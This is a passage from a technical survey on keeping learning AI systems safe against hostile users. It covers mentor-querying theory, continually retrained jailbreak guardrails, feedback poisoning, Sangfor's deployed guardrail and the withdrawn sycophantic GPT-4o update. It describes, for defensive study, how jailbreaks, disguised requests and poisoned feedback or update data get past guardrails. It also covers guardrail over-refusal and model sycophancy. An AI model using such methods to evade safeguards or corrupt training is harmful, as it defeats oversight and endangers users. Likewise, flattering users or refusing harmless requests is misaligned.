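The total loss here is a form of policy regret, because V₀ is what the aligned model would have achieved if it had acted from the start, with the world reacting to its actions. A limit on ρ replaces the limit on users' memory. The adversary that forever punishes one particular first choice makes ρ equal to 999,999 over a million rounds, so the bound is useless against it.

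The argument also assumes that the trainer knows each decision's later consequences. The adversaries used to prove the T^(2/3) lower bounds hide them. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the consequences exactly, since some take years to appear. He would settle for a system that does as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

The larger gap is that the standard bound requires convexity, which language models lack. Christiano replies that the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find, since if gradient descent gets stuck, it holds back the aligned model as well as the real one. The standard bound also concerns fixed weights, whereas his aligned model is a counterpart of the current system and improves along with it. He expects similar methods to cover this. These expectations are plausible but unproven, and experience with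 ordinary training data is weak evidence about inputs that users choose because training handles them badly.

The delay matters a great deal in Christiano's formula. With ρ = 1 and a million decisions, ρk√T reaches a million at k = 1,000, so the bound allows the maximum loss on every decision. That is more pessimistic than necessary. Updating in batches, as with Hedge, multiplies the undelayed bound by only √k. This gives ρ√(kT), the usual rate for delayed feedback, or about 31,600 for k = 1,000, leaving out constants. But if one decision could cost as much as 32 ordinary ones, even this bound would reach a million. (A later section looks at how long real updates take.)

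Neither formula limits what happens before the first correction, when a new attack can cause up to ρk in harm. The low-stakes condition also requires that nothing can corrupt the training process or take control away from people within that time. Christiano points out that even when this condition holds, things could go badly wrong in thousands of small steps if people do not understand what the AI is doing.

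### Why a low average is not enough

If each round carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that ends everything, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

Sublinear regret does not protect against mistakes that cannot be undone. If the per-round risks of disaster add up to √T over T rounds, the average risk falls from 1% per round over 10,000 rounds to 0.1% over a million, but the chance of avoiding disaster also falls, from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to below 10⁻⁴³⁰. To be safe over a long horizon, a learner has to keep the total risk small, which is much harder than keeping the average small.

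Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make this the learner's objective. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crash. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ is the chance that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret compares the mentor's chance with the agent's:

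Regret = μ₁(x₁, m(x₁)) × … × μ_T(x_T, m(x_T)) − μ₁(x₁, y₁) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Here x_t is the input in round t, y_t is the agent's action, and m(x) is the mentor's action for input x. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of getting through all T rounds and the agent a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04.

Both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should tend to zero as the horizon grows. The agent can't undo extra risk it has already taken, but it can be more careful from the start if it expects a longer run. In reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so the agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

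### Why asking now and then can fail

An answer about one input is useful only if it tells the agent something about others. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which says that the mentor's action for a similar input is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the current one:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension per feature, and L is a constant. If L = 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the mentor's answer to one input for the other changes the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

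This assumption alone is not enough to rule out catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks the mentor for help shrinks toward zero, the agent's worst-case regret tends to 1, the highest possible value. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. Divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and a coin flip decides which. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so the agent can't learn anything about one section from another. With L = 1, the wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe.

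The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025%, and together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about one in 77,000. No user in this example is hostile. The result holds even if the agent knows L and the full list of inputs in advance.

### An algorithm that asks less and less

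The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that the problem becomes solvable if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that class is learnable in the usual sense. It must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. For two actions, their algorithm does the following in each round:

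1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and updates Hedge's weights on the policies.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks at the action that policy recommends.
3. It finds the nearest earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is further away than a set distance, it asks the mentor.
4. If not, it takes the recommended action.

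Hedge limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits the harm from each disagreement. The agent acts on its own only when the mentor has approved the same action for a nearby input, so local generalisation caps the extra risk at L times the distance threshold. The difference between the two products in the regret is at most the sum of these extra risks.

In the running example, suppose the mentor is a human reviewer who follows one of the 1,000 rules. The only feature is a risk score between 0 and 1, and L = 1. For a million requests, the algorithm sets p to 10% and the distance to 0.0001. Hedge's choice then differs from the reviewer's at most about 1,400 times on average, so the extra chance of a catastrophe is at most about 14%. The agent queries the reviewer about 100,000 times at random and at most about 21,000 times because an input is unfamiliar.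 For a billion requests, the bound on the extra risk falls to about 1.4%, and the agent queries at random on 3.2% of requests.

For n features and a class with Littlestone dimension d, the regret is of order dL·T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), times a factor that depends on d and on how widely the inputs are spread. With more than two actions, the agent can run one copy of the algorithm per action, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

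If a user deceives the reviewer into approving something disastrous, the agent may do the same without incurring any regret. The reviewer must also follow a single policy from the class throughout, which is difficult for one person and even harder for a team working in shifts.

### Hostile inputs

If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the guarantee holds even when an adaptive adversary chooses the inputs, however much users probe the agent. Plaut and colleagues also give a method for learning a cutoff on a continuous line, a problem where an adversary can force an ordinary learner to make mistakes forever.

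That method divides the line into short intervals and asks the mentor once in each. It reuses the answer for later inputs in the same interval, and after a set number of uses it splits the interval in half and asks again. An adversary that repeatedly targets the cutoff can still cause many disagreements, but each split halves the most risk a disagreement can add. For a million inputs between 0 and 1, with L = 1 and 20,000 starting intervals, the agent asks at most 100,000 questions and adds at most 1% to the risk. It remains open whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable in this way when inputs are arbitrary.

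Hostile users can overload the mentor, though. The bound on questions grows with the spread of the inputs raised to the power n, because each unfamiliar input prompts a question. If scores ranged from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 1, users could space a million requests 0.0002 apart, and the agent in the example would ask about every one. More features make this much easier. Ten features between 0 and 1 give 10⁴⁰ cubes with sides of 0.0001, so in practice users would never run out of unfamiliar requests. The operator could reduce the number of questions by raising the distance at which the agent asks, but each disagreement could then do more harm.

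Local generalisation also rules out sharp boundaries, where a tiny change to a request turns a safe answer into a disastrous one. Plaut and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose the mentor takes a different action only within one narrow interval, and a single departure from the mentor's policy is fatal. The class of intervals has a VC dimension of just 2. But if the interval is one of about 31,600 equal sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, there is a 97% chance that it never asks about that section. About 32 inputs will fall there, and the agent will almost certainly make a fatal mistake.

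Text seems full of sharp boundaries, since changing one word or digit can make an instruction lethal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replies that a good representation would place such cases far apart. For example, if the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, the representation should separate spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm. The agent doesn't need to know the representation or the value of L, but it must be able to measure distances between inputs in that representation, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

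No such detector exists, and attackers have more reason to target this assumption than any other. Someone who disguises a dangerous request as a familiar one is trying to make the measured distance small while the real distance is large. If they succeed, the agent acts without asking and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Environments with no way back

So far, the agent has only had to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper considers an agent that must also do useful work in an environment where some actions have permanent effects. Each action leads to a new state of the environment with some probability. Nobody resets the agent, and some states have no exit.

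Without help, no algorithm can guarantee that an agent will avoid irreversible mistakes. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Some earlier theorems avoid this problem by measuring regret only from the state the agent has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell has zero regret, since no action could improve its situation. Policy regret corrects the same flaw, and Plaut and colleagues correct it in the same way, by comparing the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the start.

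Any agent with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe provably earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The guarantee must hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so a catastrophe can be defined as ending up in any set of states that the mentor would tend to avoid. An agent that avoids all such catastrophes must reach roughly the same states as the mentor. If its total extra risk over T rounds is at most R, and each round's reward is between 0 and 1, it earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor.

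The paper also shows that the cautious part of the algorithm works with other learners besides Hedge. In the running example, the agent could use the halving algorithm described earlier:

- The agent asks the mentor at random in 10% of rounds. With 1,000 rules, these questions can reveal at most nine disagreements.
- Random questions reveal one disagreement in ten, so the average number of disagreements is at most 90.
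- With the same distance of 0.0001 as before, the extra risk is at most 0.9%, compared with 14% for the version with Hedge, and the number of questions is about the same.

If the same conditions hold in an environment with permanent effects, the agent loses at most about 9,000 in reward over a million rounds.

The results are much weaker with more features. With n features and T rounds, the general bounds on lost reward and on questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 with one feature and 534,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe this as "only barely sublinear" and suggest giving the agent examples at the start, so that it does not have to cover the whole space with questions.

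The environment in this model is also less hostile than in the previous one. Its transition probabilities are fixed from the beginning, so users' reactions to the agent can depend only on the current state and the agent's latest action. The model can represent a user who holds a grudge if the state includes a record of past events, which adds features, but it cannot represent attackers who invent new methods along the way.

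### Bayesian alternatives

Two earlier approaches use probabilities over possible environments instead of distances between inputs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment and its advisor. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

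The advisor can be mediocre as long as it never enters a trap, meaning a state that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve, and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. An agent with such an advisor can end up close to optimal, whereas Plaut's papers only guarantee that the agent will match its mentor.

Kosoy's agent also needs little help. The model discounts future rewards, so an effective horizon takes the place of T. For an effective horizon of a million rounds, the regret is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000, and the number of requests for help is of order T^(1/4), or about 32. But these rates leave out large factors. With ten hypotheses, two actions, and an advisor that takes the best action at least 10% of the time, the worst-case regret bound is, up to a constant, more than twice the highest possible regret.

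*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that considers a set of models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. A single parameter sets how many models it considers, and therefore how pessimistic it is. Pessimism discourages it from trying anything new, so it may defer to a mentor at any time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring tends to zero. According to the 2025 paper, however, guarantees of this kind cover only the agent's performance from the state it has reached, so they exclude earlier irreversible losses.

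Safety also trades off against usefulness. In a forum post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act. He is unsure how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust.

Both methods require the agent's hypotheses to include the true environment or something close to it. When users are hostile, the hypotheses must include whatever strategy those users are following. Updating beliefs over a long list of hypotheses is also intractable in most realistic settings, so Plaut and colleagues use distances instead.

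### Caution without a mentor

Some systems have nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent with only two choices. It can commit, which means carrying out a policy it already has, or abstain, which gives a reward of zero. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The policy works well for a typical input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The agent learns the reward, with some noise, only when it commits. This makes the problem harder than the one with injected requests, where the service learned the right answer even after abstaining.

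An agent that always commits in the first round, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret. This happens when extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the typical input infinite. Many standard algorithms for bandit feedback begin by trying every action once, so they would fail in this case.

The second result concerns inputs that are all very unfamiliar. Suppose that every input is at distance T from the typical one, where T is the number of rounds, and that committing either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 1 − LT. With L = 1 and a million rounds, committing once to find out which could give a reward of −999,999. Never committing could miss a reward of 1 in every round. Every algorithm therefore has regret proportional to T in at least one of the two cases.

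Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret for inputs that are independent draws from any fixed distribution. It works as follows:

1. It draws a ball around the typical input with a radius of ln T, about 13.8 for a million rounds, and always abstains outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small cubes.
3. In each cube, it commits until the observed rewards show that committing there is harmful, and then abstains in that cube from then on.

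Mistakes inside the ball can cause large losses, but no single mistake can lose more than about L·ln T. Outside the ball, the agent gives up any reward it could have earned. It loses little this way if extreme inputs are very rare, but if the share of inputs beyond a distance r falls only as 1/r, the agent ignores about 7% of a million inputs.

The regret bound is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1), plus the loss from those missed opportunities. Always abstaining has a regret of at most T, and ignoring constants, the bound doesn't fall below T until about 25 million rounds, even with one feature. The algorithm must also know L and how noisy the rewards are. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no absolute catastrophes, because any fixed loss becomes small relative to T over a long enough horizon.

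The guarantee does not hold when users choose their inputs. With two features and a million rounds, the ball contains about 600,000 cubes, and the agent commits at least once in every cube where an input appears. A hostile user could send one request from each harmful cube, and the agent would carry out its policy every time.

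## Experiments with language models that keep learning

No theorem in the previous sections covers retraining a whole language model, so the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers let a defence update while attackers try to get past it, and most report the attack success rate, the share of harmful attempts that work.

### Updating a guardrail

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly a guardrail can recover from jailbreaks, instead of trying to build one that no jailbreak can beat. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each screened by Llama Guard 2, a guardrail with eight billion parameters. In the best method, another language model wrote up to 1,000 variants of a single successful example of each strategy, and the researchers retrained the guardrail on them. Attack success fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attempts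 with the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions of those strategies. Without the variants, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on the two test sets combined, compared with about 1.3% with them.

The researchers made a single update and had prepared the test attacks in advance, so no attacker reacted to the new guardrail. The method also assumes that someone notices a harmful answer after the model has given it. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response may not be enough where one harmful answer can do great damage. This limit corresponds to the low-stakes condition from the previous section.

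*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automated the detection of new attacks with a guardrail that flags unfamiliar prompts. The guardrail has 137 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It flagged about 95% of 1,050 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged roughly 33 of 954 ordinary prompts. The experiment then introduced ten types of jailbreak one after another, with about 50 prompts of each type to learn from and 50 for testing. The guardrail updated after every prompt it learned from. It reached its best blocking rate after a median of two updates, though the slowest type took 38. When a single copy learned all ten types in sequence, it blocked between 98% and 100% of the test attacks on average.

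These attacks didn't react to the guardrail either, and the updates used only prompts that the detector had correctly identified as jailbreaks. In live use, the detector's false alarms would also trigger updates. Missed jailbreaks matter more when users are hostile. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that harmful content resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger an update.

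In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does change. It expands its stock of strategies from 50 to 200 in stages, while a guardrail based on the open model Qwen3Guard is retrained on attacks against its own latest version. The final guardrail flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks. A guardrail trained on the same amount of data, but from a fixed set of the final attacker's prompts, flagged 89.6%. Continual updating roughly halved the share of missed prompts, from 10.4% to 5.0%.

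The updates also helped against families of attacks that Qi and colleagues had left out of training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guardrail and 26% of the time against the last one. If the attacker kept its original 50 strategies, the rate fell only to 49%, so the guardrail needed an improving attacker to learn from. But the attacker with 150 strategies got past the early guardrail 84% of the time, and any service whose attackers improve faster than it updates is in the same position.

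### Updating the model or its notes

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) retrained the model that answers users, Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. In each scenario, it had to follow several rules at once while another model tried to make it break one. The attacker had three tries per scenario and learned after each whether it had succeeded. The 100 scenarios were split into five blocks of 20, and Qwen3-8B trained on the results as they came in.

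Without learning, the model resisted attacks in 27.2% of scenarios. Putting records of earlier attacks into its context window didn't help, and it then resisted in 24.1%. Fallah and colleagues suggest that this is because the defender has to obey every rule while an attacker needs only one weakness, and each scenario combines the rules in a new way. Three methods of updating the weights raised the rate to 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%. The best of these, self-distillation, gives feedback on an attempt to a slowly changing copy of the model, then trains the model towards the copy's response.

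The 75.2% score covers all five blocks, including scenarios the model had already trained on. The model averaged 61.2% on later blocks it had not yet reached, which is a better estimate of how it would handle new attacks. Both figures are for an attacker with three tries. The untrained model resisted 54.3% of the time when the attacker had one try and 16.1% when it had five, so more tries would probably lower the trained model's score too. Updating weights can also fail outright. One of the weaker methods did best when each example stayed in the training pool for 25 updates, but collapsed at 50.

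Written notes can work better than they did in that experiment. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) kept the weights frozen. After each task, the same language model, called separately, judges whether the outcome was harmful. If it was, the system writes a short policy on what to check for and how to respond. It then retrieves the policies that seem relevant to later requests. The table gives the success rates of two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, which refine their prompts using the defended model's replies.

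| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best of four fixed defences | Evolving policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

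The benefit is very large for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest model to attack. For the other two models, the best fixed defence came within four percentage points in three of the four comparisons.

The form of the notes affected how well they protected the model. Against AutoDAN-Turbo on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, storing the successful attacks themselves reduced the attack success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning them into policies reduced it to 28.1%, and merging related policies under general ones lowered it further to 17.8%. This may partly explain why raw records did not help Qwen3-8B, although the models and tasks also differed.

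Le and colleagues also tested AutoDAN-Turbo on a sequence of 100 harmful goals. It achieved 98 against the undefended model, with a median of three attempts, and ten against the evolving policies, with a median of 11.5 attempts. The earliest attacks got through because the defence learns from successful attacks, so its memory was empty until some had succeeded.

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a defence that shortens that delay by learning during the attack. As an attacker refined its prompts, the defended model's replies stayed closer to a refusal than to an answer. Under Prompt Restoration, a defence used for comparison, the replies moved closer to an answer.

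### Longer contests

More rounds of training don't always bring more protection. *FORK* (2026) alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail, then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. The attackers' average success rate within five attempts fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and to 32.7% after its second, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. These figures come from the 65 cases used in training, so they are weak evidence about new cases. The third version of the attacker did better than the fourth against the first three guardrails, so a developer who tests only against the newest attacker may overestimate a defence.

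Whether a defence improves can depend on the measure. *CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds of training between an attacker and a defender. The average harm score of the defender's answers to five attacks not used in training fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.115 after the third, while the training attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%. That attacker was making more attempts but getting less useful answers, so its harm score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. Against this attacker, the defence would therefore get worse under a loss function that counts every breach as 1, but improve under one that weighs breaches by the harm in the answer.

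Later attackers have also broken defences that did well in their own tests. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a language model together with an attacker and reports that the model stays robust on harmful prompts. Qi and colleagues' attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against each of the models released by MAGIC and a similar project. *GPT-Red* (2026) tries to widen the range of attacks by training one attacker against several defenders at once. This makes the test harder, but it still involves only one attacker. An experiment can show that a defence helps against the attackers tested, but it can't provide a bound that holds for all attackers, because the next one may use an untested method.

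### Regret, ordinary users and tampering

Peng et al., Yang et al., Qi et al., Le et al. and Fallah et al. all report success rates or similar scores for their experiments, but not regret. To measure policy regret against an attacker who reacts, researchers would have to rerun the whole attack for each alternative defence.

One test by Le and colleagues comes close to measuring policy regret. They ran X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 three times. The cumulative attack success rate was 23.4% without a defence, 9.4% with policies that kept evolving, and 13.4% with policies that stopped changing after the first 100 harmful goals. Compared with stopping, continued learning has a policy regret of about −4 per 100 attacks. This is a low bar, because the comparator class contains only the strategy of stopping and having no defence. Most of the benefit, ten of the 14 percentage points, came from what the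 system had learned early on.

Le and colleagues aim to minimise the average number of harmful outcomes while keeping the system's usefulness above a set level. This goal uses no benchmark and is closer to realised harm than regret is, though it depends on the judge recognising harm. They warn that the method does not guarantee safety.

Most of these studies also measure the effect on ordinary users, since a guardrail can stop every attack by blocking all requests. Peng and colleagues found only a minimal increase in refusals of ordinary requests to ChatGPT. They had trained the guardrail on requests from the same collection as the test requests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary data stayed steady, with an F1 score of about 85%. That score combines missed harmful prompts with false alarms, so one can't tell from it how many harmless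 requests the guardrail blocked. Fallah and colleagues tested their model only under attack, so they did not measure the effect on ordinary users.

The guardrail that Qi and colleagues trained let through nearly 100% of everyday prompts, but only 80.0% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark designed to detect excessive refusals. In training, they disguised harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones, so that the guardrail could not treat a disguise as proof of bad intent. Without this step, the benchmark figure was 59.0%, and without any harmless prompts in training it was 25.0%. Both omissions made the guardrail catch more harmful prompts. *MAGIC* found a similar effect in a model trained on fixed data without an attacker, which refused harmful prompts very reliably but also refused many harmless ones that resembled attacks.

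Evolving policies had smaller side effects. Le and colleagues applied policies learned from harmful tasks to a separate set of harmless ones. The model's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and its rate of unnecessary refusals rose from zero to 5.1%. When the policies kept evolving during the harmless tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Although nobody had lied, the system received false feedback because the judge misclassified some legitimate tasks as harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar tasks.

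A trade-off also appears in *CAITLYN* (2026), where AI agents write rules to detect attacks hidden in material that other agents read. An attacker who could see the rules got 38 altered attacks past them. One update was enough to detect all 38, but it raised the false-alarm rate on harmless inputs from 0.4% to 2.0%, which *CAITLYN* describes as a slight increase. For a service that handles a million harmless requests, that would mean 16,000 more false alarms. The test doesn't show what a second or third update would add.

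In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker tries to get past the defence but does not try to corrupt the learning process. In *CLaaS*, a program that checks the rules supplies the rewards, and *AdaptiveGuard* learns only from confirmed attacks. But anyone whose inputs are used in an update can try to corrupt it. Peng and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers who know the update method might exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrated such an attack, which can make the retrained guardrail block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks, and calculated that 18 corrupted examples would make up 1% of the guardrail's training data. Sharing updates between organisations adds another risk. *CAITLYN* discusses an attacker who poses as an honest participant and submits fabricated attacks to a shared library of rules.

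### One user's feedback

An experiment needs only one successful attack to prove that a system can fail. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to challenge the common assumption that one person's thumbs up or down has too little weight among everyone else's to change what a model tells other people.

In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, the attacker is an ordinary user of a chatbot trained on user feedback. The user chooses what to ask and how to rate the answers, but cannot write the answers and has no direct access to the training data. The researchers simulated this with 2,000 training examples, 200 (10%) from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B, another model of about the same size.

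One goal was to make the model treat invented animals as real. In a test with two possible answers, Zephyr-7B chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. The lower figure is about what guessing would give, so in that case the model no longer favored the true answer but did not clearly favor the false one either. In similar tests, the rate at which the model chose false financial news rose from 34% to about 81%, and the attacked model chose insecure code over secure code 53% of the time.

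Hillel and colleagues also tested an attacker who could insert training examples directly, which no ordinary user can do. The model then chose the false answer 97% of the time and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper bound on what this kind of training can make a model believe, and do not measure what a user can achieve with a feedback button.

The gap between the two attackers is widest in open-ended answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the ordinary user's attack had little effect on what the model wrote about invented animals or financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of open-ended answers were false. The attack was more effective with insecure code, where 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw after only the original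 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does sometimes than to change what it has already learned.

Even when 100 poisoned examples about financial news were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues say this is probably because the honest feedback concerns other subjects and so doesn't correct the model on this one.

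In the running example, a single dishonest user can produce 100 false reports. Hedge's limit on the damage per false report doesn't carry over to a language model, where one example can affect the answers given to everyone who asks about the same subject. The theorems on steering a learner describe a related weakness, in which the attacker controls all the evidence about the options that matter.

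The damage would also be hard to notice for a developer who checked only general ability before releasing an update. On a short test of general knowledge, the model that an ordinary user had attacked scored about 60%, close to its original 63%.

The simulation was limited to small open models and a narrow set of false claims, and Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards that companies apply to their own feedback data. It also stopped after training on one batch, so it doesn't show whether honest users would later correct the model. Most of the results come from a training method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the effect was only about 11% in the two-answer test and 5% in open-ended answers. These figures are far below 51%, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

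Some real user feedback already rewards bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a case from existing chat logs in which a user praised a model for answers it gave after a jailbreak. Training on that praise would have strengthened the harmful behaviour, whether or not the user meant to influence the model.

One response is to add human review and limits between feedback and updates. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), signs of a new attack or an error start an investigation but never change a policy automatically. The system limits how many examples any one source can contribute, and the component that proposes a change cannot alter the labels or approve its own proposal. These measures would make an attack from a single account harder but would do less against someone with many accounts. Each review also adds to the delay before an update.

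## What has been observed in deployed systems

Few companies publish details of how they respond to adversarial users of their deployed systems. The fullest account of a guardrail that keeps learning after deployment describes one that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company, makes and supplies to other businesses.

### A guardrail updated from live traffic

Sangfor put the original version into production on 30 March 2026. It is a small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that labels each exchange as harmful or harmless. Since April, AI agents have done most of the work of updating it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the loop, which runs whenever a new kind of harmful request gets through:

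1. Sangfor's security team learns of the failure from a customer, an internal test, published research or software that groups together conversations unlike the training data. The team confirms that the threat is real, describes it and collects at least 30 examples.
2. An agent writes about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. Some of the harmless ones closely resemble attacks, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block a whole topic or style.
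3. Another agent checks these examples and runs the current guardrail on them. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the rest.
4. A third agent trains a new guardrail on all the data kept so far and tests it. To qualify for release, the new version needs an F1 score of at least 95% on the new threat and may lose no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise the agent trains it further or sends the task back to step 2.

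People confirm each threat, which takes about two hours including collecting examples, and take over if the agents fail twice. Sangfor keeps the confirmation step partly to make the update loop harder to poison. A user who floods the service with misleading requests can't start an update alone, and the training labels don't come from users' ratings.

Over two months, 15 new threats required an update, and the loop dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language for which the agents could not write good examples. Before April, the security team could handle three or four threats a month, so it would have dealt with six to eight of the 15 in the same time.

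An automated update in Sangfor's loop takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the guardrail needs extra training. Manual updates took 40 to 90 hours. For a service with a million requests a day, automation reduces the update delay k from 1.7–3.8 million requests to 0.67–1 million. If one request in 10,000 used a new jailbreak that always worked, it would succeed about 170 to 375 times during a manual update and 67 to 100 times during an automated one. Sangfor's loop is not Hedge, but the same change in delay would lower Hedge's bound for 1,000 rules over a year from 13–19% of all requests to 8–10%.

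The true delays are longer, because these hours seem to exclude both the time before anyone notices an attack and the review before release. The detection software alerts the team only when a group contains at least 30 conversations. An attack used once a day would take a month to trigger an alert, though a customer might report it sooner.

The table gives the guardrail's F1 scores, in per cent, on six of the 15 threats, in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

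| Threat | Original version | Just before its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.2 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| Harmful requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

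The guardrail did not forget earlier threats as it learned new ones, and its scores on six public benchmarks changed by −0.2 to +3 points. But updates for one threat gave only limited protection against the next, so each new kind of attack had to succeed before the guardrail learned to stop it. Laboratory defences that learn from successful attacks have the same weakness.

The updates reduced both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. The original guardrail caught 43% of harmful gambling requests, and the version updated for that threat caught 99%. After the relevant update, blocking of harmless role-play requests fell from 67% to 1.7%.

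These comparisons favour the updated versions, because the researchers chose threats that had already got past the guardrail. They also come from test sets, and the paper, which Sangfor employees co-wrote, doesn't report how many harmful requests got through in live use before or after the updates. To measure how much harm the updates prevented, Sangfor would have to leave a random group of customers on the original version, which would expose them to attacks it already knew how to stop.

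### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Ratings from users who were not hostile contributed to OpenAI's best-known failed update. In April 2025, the company released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

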